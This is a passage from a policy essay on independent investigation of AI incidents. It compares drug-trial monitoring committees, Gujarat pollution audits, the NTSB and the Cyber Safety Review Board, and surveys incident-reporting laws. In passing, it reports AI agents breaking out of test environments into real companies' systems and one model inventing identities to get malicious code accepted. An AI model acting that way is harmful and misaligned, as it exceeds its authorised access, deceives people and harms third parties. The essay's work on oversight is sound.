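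### What would a standing panel need?

The table compares a typical DMC with a panel that could investigate AI incidents.

| | Data monitoring committee | Standing AI incident panel |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts its work | Scheduled reviews of results | Alerts from developers, evaluators, their staff or victims; random checks of logs |
| Evidence | Trial results, through an independent statistician | Original logs, prompts, approvals, contracts, emails and interviews |
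| Questions | Is the trial still safe and worth continuing? | What happened, who made the decisions, and are the test's scores reliable? |
| Power over the test | Advises the sponsor | Can suspend the test |
| Report | Confidential, to the sponsor | Public, with a copy to a public body |

The random checks matter because a panel that waited for Anthropic or Irregular to contact it would have missed the first break-in for as long as the companies did. Reading a small sample of transcripts would probably not have found such rare events, but searching the network logs could have shown that the machines were online.

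The power to suspend a test is the most controversial addition. Sponsors keep the final decision in drug trials partly because stopping one by mistake can waste years of work and delay a useful treatment. An AI evaluator can usually restart a test within days, so a mistaken suspension does much less harm. Frequent suspensions could still push developers to do more testing in-house, where the panel might have no role. To reduce that risk, the charter could limit a suspension to the affected test environment and make it lapse after a few days unless the panel gave written reasons for extending it. The evaluator's staff should still shut down a dangerous run without waiting for the panel.

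The panel would also need to decide what its report includes. Its charter could list the only grounds for redaction, such as victims' personal data or an unpatched security flaw. A developer could argue that a passage met one of those grounds, but the panel would decide. Also sending the full report to a public body would make it harder for a contributor to hide a finding. If the incident involved AISI, the report should go to a different public body.

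The charter should set a deadline for telling victims about the break-in, which they may not have noticed. Victims should also be able to send evidence to the panel and comment on its description of what happened to them.

Members need skills beyond those required for the expected danger. VIGOR's committee was prepared to assess stomach problems but had to assess heart attacks. Agents in the Trajectory Labs evaluation probed a real website during a test that was not about hacking, so a panel of only alignment researchers would have needed help from a security specialist. Specialists in employment records or contracts might be just as useful in a dispute over who approved a setting.

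However well it is drafted, a charter binds only the parties that sign it, so the panel could ask a hosting company or a former employee for evidence but could not force them to provide it. Even a company that had signed could refuse, and the panel could then only publish the refusal or sue for breach of contract. Developers could deter evaluators from refusing by agreeing not to hire any that had broken the charter, but evaluators lack similar leverage because they need developers' business.

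Someone would also have to choose and pay the members. If developers did both, the charter should at least give members fixed terms and prevent anyone from dismissing them during an investigation. It should also ban them from working for any contributor for some time afterwards, which would have ruled out Weinblatt's contract with Merck.

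## Does it matter who chooses and pays the investigator?

Nobody can rerun the VIGOR trial with a chair who has no ties to Merck to see whether Weinblatt's ties made a difference. But economists have run a similar experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, kept the old arrangement at others, and had somebody else repeat the auditors' measurements. The study concerns routine audits, not investigations, but it is the best evidence available on this question.

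### What happened when factories could no longer pick their auditors?

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

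*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator at 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

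Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%.

Average pollution from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

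The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting the electricity, for extreme violations. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a factory expected somebody to act on them.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better firms joining or from auditors having more money.

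The evidence for two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed then might explain the jump. Audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they expected checks there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

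They also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can take the extra money without doing better work. If factories can still choose their auditors, a lenient one will win business, and if the fee is too low, even an auditor assigned at random will skip measurements. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not show it.

Investigations can be harder to check than these audits, in which a college could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with the auditor's. No similar measurement can show whether Anthropic or Irregular misunderstood the other. An accuracy bonus would be especially hard to copy, because an investigator paid for agreeing with a second team might stick to safe conclusions. But a second team could recheck simpler findings, such as how many runs reached the internet.

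The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The regulator found the results persuasive enough to extend the reforms across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits whom. Factories pay a fixed price. A company can evidently pay for an inquiry without choosing who carries it out.

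### Do company-funded trials reach different results?

Medicine has far more data on whether it matters who pays, but no experiment as good as Gujarat's. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

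Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 company-funded ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, too few to show a difference in either direction.

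These ratios don't prove misconduct, because nobody assigned the funding at random and companies may pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. They can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Even when run honestly, such a trial doesn't show whether a rival's drug is better.

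Sloppy methods, as usually measured, do not explain the gap either. Cochrane found no difference on most measures, and company-funded studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some authors described their findings too favourably.

In an AI investigation, the choice of questions is more worrying than the investigator's financial ties. An investigator with no financial tie to OpenAI would still have been limited to METR's seven questions under the same terms.

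Funding also affects whether people believe a sound result. BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) describes a study in which doctors read about hypothetical drugs. They were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after one funded by the US National Institutes of Health, even when the methods were the same. Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that doctors should judge a trial by its design. That advice works when readers can see the design, but much of the evidence about an AI incident is confidential, so readers have little to judge by except who did the work and on what terms.

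### What did JAMA's rule achieve?

In 2005 the medical journal JAMA adopted a policy to reduce companies' influence over the analysis of trial data. If a company had paid for a trial and analysed the data itself, JAMA would publish the results only after an academic statistician had independently analysed the data. No other major journal followed, according to American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013).

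*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials with any company support that three journals published in the three years before and after the rule. The number fell from 107 to 63 in *JAMA*, but rose from 155 to 196 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 106 to 129 in *The Lancet*.

The researchers could count only published trials, so they could not tell whether JAMA had received fewer from companies or rejected more. Companies may well have taken their trials to journals with looser requirements, and there were rumours of a boycott, but JAMA's editors said that the total number of randomised trials submitted had kept rising. Trials that companies had only partly funded or supplied with drugs also became rarer in JAMA, even though academics generally analysed those already. Nobody measured whether the trials JAMA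 published had become more reliable.

JAMA dropped the rule in 2013. Its editor, Howard Bauchner, said that during his two years in charge the extra analyses had generally not led to "meaningful changes" in the results. Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013) reports that JAMA kept the right to request a trial's entire dataset if its reviewers had concerns. The article, which is sympathetic to industry, presents the decision as proof that the rule had been unnecessary.

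Independent analysis can be useful even if it rarely changes a result. A company that expects an outsider to redo its analysis has a reason to get it right the first time, and one with something to hide could publish elsewhere. Pyke and colleagues argued in 2010 that independent analysis "creates a strong incentive for honest behaviour". *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* cites this argument against JAMA's decision to drop its rule requiring such analysis. Bauchner also said that some people in universities and industry saw the rule as a barrier to publishing important trials. That complaint is hard to answer when the check rarely changes a result. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that company analysts alone had analysed about one in five of the 600 most cited trials from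 those years.

A strict rule that only one AI company adopted would be easy for evaluators to avoid. If Anthropic accepted whichever investigator an outside body appointed and its competitors did not, an evaluator that disliked this could work for the competitors instead. Gujarat's factories couldn't avoid their audit rule so easily, because the regulator could close any that failed to submit an audit. Even so, roughly 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted none in a given year, often saying that the requirement didn't apply to them.

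### How do developers choose evaluators now?

Developers mostly choose their own assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body, describes its members' practice. They bring in outsiders at the times and in the depth they consider most useful, and give them only the information necessary. The guidance treats independence largely as a matter of using different methods from the developer's. It allows a company's own staff to do some of the assessment if they are sufficiently separate from the teams they are checking. It lists how to fund outside assessors as future work.

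The guidance is about testing models, so it understandably has no procedure for appointing an investigator after an incident. But a developer that follows it will already have chosen the evaluators it knows best and will probably think of them first when something goes wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and does not count a company's internal auditors as independent. It reports that philanthropies and developers pay for most AI assessment, usually under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Sometimes the public never learns the evaluator's name. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if audits became standard, but their criticism of the present arrangements still deserves weight because it applies to their own employers.

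### Is an unpaid investigator independent?

An investigator who refuses a developer's fee can still depend on that developer by holding its equity, needing access to its future models, or hoping for future jobs and contracts.

Fees can influence an investigator even if the amount doesn't depend on the findings, because the investigator may hope to be hired again. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI evaluators could stay below those levels, because so few companies develop the most advanced models.

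An investigator who owns shares in the developer has a direct stake in its reputation. Many AI experts own shares in developers, often because they used to work for them, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

Access to new models matters most to organisations that study them. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but its concern about discouraging developers from letting outsiders in still affected its drafting. A large accounting firm that charged full price might be freer to criticise, since it doesn't need access to the next model. Medical researchers have a similar problem. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* notes that the company often owns a trial's data and that the trial's academic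 authors often face limits on what they can publish.

*Future jobs and contracts*, such as Weinblatt's advisory work for Merck, can influence even an investigator with no current ties to the company. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which the investigator cannot work for the company. In a field with few employers, a long cooling-off period may discourage good candidates.

An investigator can have the same ties to an evaluator as to a developer. A firm that competes with Irregular for contracts would also have a reason to be too harsh on it, and a rule about developers' money would not cover that conflict of interest.

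### What would it cost to remove these ties?

The table sets out five remedies. None of them removes dependence on access, which needs a separate promise from the developer.

| Remedy | What it would change | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Investigators would no longer bill the company they investigate | Whoever controls the fund gains influence |
| Random or third-party appointment | A contributor could not pick a lenient investigator or promise repeat work | The team may know less about the systems involved |
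| Fixed terms | Nobody could dismiss an investigator for asking awkward questions | A poor investigator is harder to replace |
| Published contracts | Readers could see the scope, the fee and any redaction right | The ties remain, and some security details must stay secret |
| Spot checks | Investigators would expect somebody to repeat part of their work | A second team needs the same access, and some judgements have no correct answer |

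All the large developers could pay a levy into a fund for investigations, perhaps in proportion to what they spend on AI. Evaluators can cause incidents too, but a large levy could ruin a small non-profit, so they might pay only a token amount. The fund would need trustees from outside the industry, because if the developers' own association ran it, investigators would depend on all the developers instead of one.

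Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This makes sense for routine audits but less sense for investigations. After a break-in, the developer's insurer and the evaluator's insurer might each save money if the investigator blamed the other's client. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

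Choosing investigators at random prevents favouritism but may assign a biologist to a network break-in. An official who picks the team can match its skills to the case, but the companies will try to influence that official. The two methods work better together: an outside body could keep a list of qualified teams, remove any with ties to a contributor, and draw at random from those with the right skills for the case. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. The body could likewise appoint a team for a year or two, so that the team had studied the developers' systems before an incident occurred.

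Developers could promise that an evaluator's findings would not affect its access to later models. A developer could still quietly break that promise by giving the evaluator less time to test or answering its questions more slowly. Publishing what access each evaluator received before and after a critical report would make retaliation easier to spot.

### Are there enough experts?

The most serious objection to random appointment is that there may be too few investigators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised safety evaluators had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The Frontier Model Forum also says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Irregular's faulty environments affected four developers, and a rule excluding everyone with ties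 to any of those developers might exclude almost every specialist.

That is a good argument against an absolute ban on ties, but a weaker one against barring contributors from choosing the investigator. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, only 18 audit firms covered the factories in the new system, and more had applied than the researchers needed. The comparison is imperfect because measuring pollution is a standard skill, unlike reading an AI agent's transcripts. But only a handful of serious AI incidents came to light in 2026, so a panel would need only a few good teams.

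Much of the work also doesn't need AI specialists. An experienced computer security investigator can find out who opened an internet connection, and a lawyer can establish who approved it. Both professions are far larger than AI evaluation. An appointing body could choose a lead investigator from either profession who has no ties to any contributor, then add AI specialists for particular technical questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar role for people who have recently left a developer. They also want to train academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

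The risk is that the specialist does all the real work and the lead investigator only makes the investigation look independent. Brundage and colleagues think it may help to require the lead to sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. The report could also identify which findings relied on a specialist with ties to a company, so that a second specialist with ties to a different company could recheck them.

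One advantage of a small field is that everybody knows everybody's record. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but note that American experience suggests this is not enough without oversight. If only two teams qualify for a case, drawing lots still stops a contributor from choosing the friendlier one. If only one qualifies, the appointing body should say so, publish the team's ties, and have somebody else recheck a sample of its findings.

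## What could a public investigation body do that others cannot?

Choosing investigators by lot would stop a developer from picking a friendly one, but it would not require anyone to answer the investigators' questions. METR had to ask OpenAI for each dataset, and has no agreement that requires Irregular to explain who opened the internet connection. Plane crash investigators face the same problem, because the manufacturer, the airline and sometimes the government hold the evidence. Most countries therefore give a public body the legal right to take that evidence, and keep that body separate from the regulator.

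### How did aviation separate investigators from regulators?

Annex 13 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, covers accident investigations. Under the annex, an investigation exists only to prevent further accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Courts can still assign blame or liability in separate proceedings. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere.

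Aviation regulators certify aircraft and license airlines, so a crash often raises questions about the regulators' own decisions, just as the injuries in London and Rennes raised questions about the medicines agencies' decisions.

The United States separated accident investigation from aviation regulation in stages. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which provided its funding and administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and airlines. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB urged the FAA to require changes to the door, but the FAA settled for an informal promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and 346 people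 died. Anyone investigating the second crash had to ask why the FAA had not done more after the first.

Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act at the end of 1974, and the NTSB left the Department of Transportation the following April. In the act, Congress found that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency". The president appoints the board's five members for fixed terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party.

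The NTSB gave up enforcement power in return for its independence, so it can only recommend changes. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA ran the control tower and had laid out the helicopter routes, so two parts of the government, the army and the FAA, may have contributed. Within six weeks the NTSB published figures from the FAA's own data showing that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years. It called the arrangement an "intolerable risk". Yet in July 2026 the board was still pressing Congress to reconcile rival House and Senate safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

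So a public investigator can embarrass its own government quickly. Getting the government to act may take much longer.

### What can the NTSB demand?

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take and test the wreckage, and inspect and copy relevant records. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, take testimony under oath, and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. The airline must preserve the wreckage and its records until the board takes charge of them.

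An equivalent duty for AI would have to cover the model and the test environment as well as the logs. METR could not replay the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had encrypted the main model. A body with the NTSB's powers could have ordered OpenAI to keep a usable copy and let investigators run it under strict security.

An investigator with legal powers still cannot obtain records that do not exist. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in January 2024, Boeing could find no paperwork for the job in which workers had left out the bolts, and it had recorded over the security video. Two months later, the NTSB's chair complained to a Senate committee that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the workers on the team involved, and Boeing then handed them over.

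The board also decides what to publish. It may publish a company's trade secret to protect public safety, normally after hearing the company's objections. In METR's arrangement with OpenAI, by contrast, the company made the final decision. Some limits on publication protect people who give evidence. The NTSB may release a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit recording but not the audio. Under Annex 13, a country should withhold witness statements unless the benefit of releasing them outweighs the damage to future investigations.

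American law also bars anyone suing for damages from using any part of a board report as evidence. Plaintiffs can use the investigators' factual reports, so a family suing an airline can rely on what the investigators measured but has to prove fault with its own experts.

This rule would matter for the Irregular incidents because the companies that Claude broke into might sue Anthropic or Irregular, which gives Anthropic and Irregular a reason to say little about how they misunderstood each other. Barring an investigator's conclusions from court would weaken that reason but not remove it, since a court could still order either of them to produce its emails. Victims would also have more to prove, but publishing the full factual record would probably make up for that.

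### Why does the NTSB let manufacturers help?

The NTSB has only about 400 staff to cover aviation, railways, shipping, roads and pipelines, and an aircraft's builder knows it better than anyone else. The board therefore invites the organisations involved to join an investigation as "parties". They must supply technical staff, not lawyers or insurers, who work under the board's lead investigator. The parties help collect and check the facts and can submit proposed conclusions, but the board's staff do the analysis and write the report without them.

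One objection to the party system is that parties learn what went wrong before the victims do and have a great deal of money at stake. RAND, a research institute, examined the system for the NTSB in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) and concluded that the prospect of lawsuits could compromise what parties contributed, especially after complex accidents. It wanted the board to draw more on universities and government laboratories.

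The investigation of the 1994 crash of USAir flight 427 near Pittsburgh shows both the value and the risk of involving the manufacturer. Boeing argued that the evidence did not show a fault in the 737's rudder and that a pilot had probably caused the fatal rudder movement. But a Boeing engineer studying data from a test of the rudder's control valve found that a jam could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. In 1999 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this was the most likely cause. The board might have missed the mechanism without Boeing's staff, but if Boeing had written the report, it might have blamed the pilots.

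The system depends on the NTSB being able to discipline a party. When Boeing told reporters unpublished details of the panel investigation in June 2024, the NTSB stopped sharing information with the company, subpoenaed it to appear at a public hearing and barred it from questioning the other participants there.

Anthropic and Irregular could assist an AI investigator on similar terms. Each has a reason to correct the other's account, and neither would control the text. The arrangement would work less well if both benefited from a vague finding, as a contractor and its largest clients might. An investigator would then need specialists from elsewhere, which is close to what RAND recommended.

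### What did the Cyber Safety Review Board achieve without a subpoena?

The United States has already tried a body of this kind for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it started work in 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were senior officials and people from private companies, all of whom had other jobs.

The board produced three reports. The first two covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and Lapsus$, a group of young hackers. Jeff Greene, a former official who helped set up the board, later argued that these two reports held nobody to account because neither was about one company's failures in one incident, according to The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US*.

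The third report, published in April 2024, did concern one company. Chinese hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials and read the email of senior American officials. The board blamed a cascade of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called for changes in its culture and leadership. Microsoft's chief executive then told staff to put security "above all else".

The board also exposed a mistake in Microsoft's public account. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. By November it had admitted to the board that this explanation was wrong, but it corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. The board never found out how the hackers got the key. Anthropic revised its own July account within two months, but no outsider could have noticed if it had not.

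All this relied on Microsoft's cooperation. The board had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to give the board a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. Microsoft sells a great deal to the government, which gave it a reason to cooperate that a smaller contractor might not have.

Critics also worried about members who worked for Microsoft's competitors. Recusal dealt with this reasonably well. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a Google executive, so she recused herself from the Microsoft review and another member, Dmitri Alperovitch, served as acting deputy chair. Conflicts of interest among the government officials on the board were harder to handle. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal departments, but the board reviewed Log4j instead. To investigate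 SolarWinds, the officials would have had to examine what their own agencies had missed.

In January 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the board, which was halfway through investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying operation against telephone networks. Several Democratic senators asked the administration to bring it back.

Australia has since set up a Cyber Incident Review Board on the same model. According to The Record, it does not assign fault but can compel information from organisations that decline to take part. Its members come largely from companies that run critical infrastructure. It did not adopt Greene's suggestion of adding specialists for particular reviews, though an AI incident would almost certainly require them.

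### What must AI companies report now?

Nobody can investigate an incident until someone reports it. California and the European Union already require companies that develop the most advanced AI models to report incidents, and New York will from January 2027. None of their laws requires evaluators to do so.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An evaluator has no duty to report, but it can use the channel open to the public. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those sent through the public channel.

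The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, if this raises catastrophic risk. That category would not obviously apply to Mythos 5 inventing identities to get malicious code accepted, because the model was deceiving a volunteer programmer rather than its developer.

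LawAI, a research group on law and AI, thought it far from clear whether the Hugging Face attack met the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws. But a California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI, which once opposed California's law, has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

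SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to enter a company, question its staff or demand its logs. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. If only a handful of incidents occur in a year, the public will learn very little.

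New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for disclosing an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports from developers and the public (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The department has broad authority to make and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so its power to investigate may depend partly on rules it has yet to write.

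SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by putting duties on computing suppliers and even auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. Its list of serious incidents is broader than California's and includes serious harm to property. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which Meta declined to sign, adds deadlines of two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

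The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and, under the EU AI Act's timetable, fine developers from August 2026. These powers do not include searching a developer's offices. The act also exempts most testing done before a model goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but lawyers could dispute whether that includes an exercise that was meant to be sealed but was accidentally connected to the internet.

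| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Must the developer report? | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Must the evaluator report? | No, but it may | No, but it may | No |
| May anyone investigate on site? | The act gives no such power | Unsettled; may depend on the new office's rules | Not under the powers over general-purpose models |

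A deadline that starts on discovery also doesn't make a company look for incidents. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, and would have met any of these deadlines if it had reported promptly then. Google, by contrast, knew about three break-ins for seven weeks before disclosing them. Under a 72-hour rule with a broader definition, an official would have known about them by early August, even if the public had heard nothing.

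If Irregular had also been required to report, an authority could have compared its account with each client's from the start. The authority would have seen that the four developers' incidents involved the same contractor, without relying on Irregular to disclose the link.

### What have lawmakers proposed since the break-ins?

Most of the American bills of 2026 would improve reporting more than investigation. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report incidents and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down dangerous models (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

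The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would create an under secretary of commerce who would receive incident reports and license outside organisations to check developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In November, three House members from both parties published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The members were still asking experts for advice on the text.

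*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 18 November 2026) describes a bill that would create an investigating body. The old cyber board's experience suggests checking whether such a bill gives the body subpoena power and a basis in statute that a new administration cannot cancel with a memo.

Ortega, a researcher at the evaluator Apollo Research, had proposed a fuller design the year before in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). A developer would first write a document arguing that its model poses no unacceptable danger to national security. Anything that weakens a claim in that document, including a near miss, would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency would then investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model and the developer's records,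 and could order every relevant developer to make improvements.

The definition is clever because it adapts to each model. A developer that had promised good containment, for example, would have to report any escape. But a developer could avoid reporting by promising little, unless somebody checked the document first. The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed a pre-release test like Irregular's. Ortega bases the investigations partly on the NTSB's, but gives the same agency the power to order changes, which in aviation belongs to the FAA. The agency would then have to investigate whether safeguards it had ordered had failed.

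Two proposed pledges would not by themselves give an investigator the right to see documents. In September 2026, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading developers to agree an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

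### What can existing authorities do already?

The police can get a warrant to search an office and seize computers, a power no AI law provides. Hugging Face did call in the FBI, but the police look for crimes, and nobody seems to have intended these break-ins. The main American hacking statute requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases no human had asked for a break-in (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Lawyers were already asking in August whether the statute could reach a company whose agent acted alone (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that Britain's equivalent, which dates from 1990, may not cover companies that release a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness.

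If prosecutors conclude that there was no crime, their evidence may never become public. In the Ketek case, they dropped the matter without settling what Aventis should have done.

Data protection authorities are a more promising route in Europe. Data protection law applies to any organisation that controls or processes personal data, so it can cover an evaluator as well as a developer. The authorities can demand information, inspect premises and equipment, and impose fines. An organisation that controls personal data generally has 72 hours to report a breach. Opus 4.7 downloaded email addresses and chat histories from a real company, and if European law covers any of those people, an authority could ask both Anthropic and Irregular how it happened. But its investigation would be limited to personal data, so it would have little reason to look into malicious code sent to a volunteer, or a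 score that the faulty environment had spoiled.

Congress can subpoena witnesses, as it did with the FDA's agents over Ketek. By early August a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Johnson reported that at a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations once they took control in January. But Congress is better at obtaining documents than at interpreting an AI agent's transcripts, and its interest in a case depends on which party holds the majority.

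Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a British minister can set up an inquiry with power to compel evidence. Like an Annex 13 investigation, it cannot rule on anyone's legal liability. An inquiry into AISI would need no new law, but the minister would write its terms of reference and could end it early.

### Would a new body arrive too late?

At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had completely changed. He first wanted to know where existing laws fell short. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, also preferred existing law, and pointed out that people had designed the sandboxes, set the objectives and supervised the runs.

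Burlison is right about the pace. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. But his argument applies mostly to technical rules. A right to read logs and question engineers does not go out of date when the next model comes out, and the NTSB still works under a statute from 1974. Chilson's point is a reason to have an investigator, since somebody has to find out which people made those decisions.

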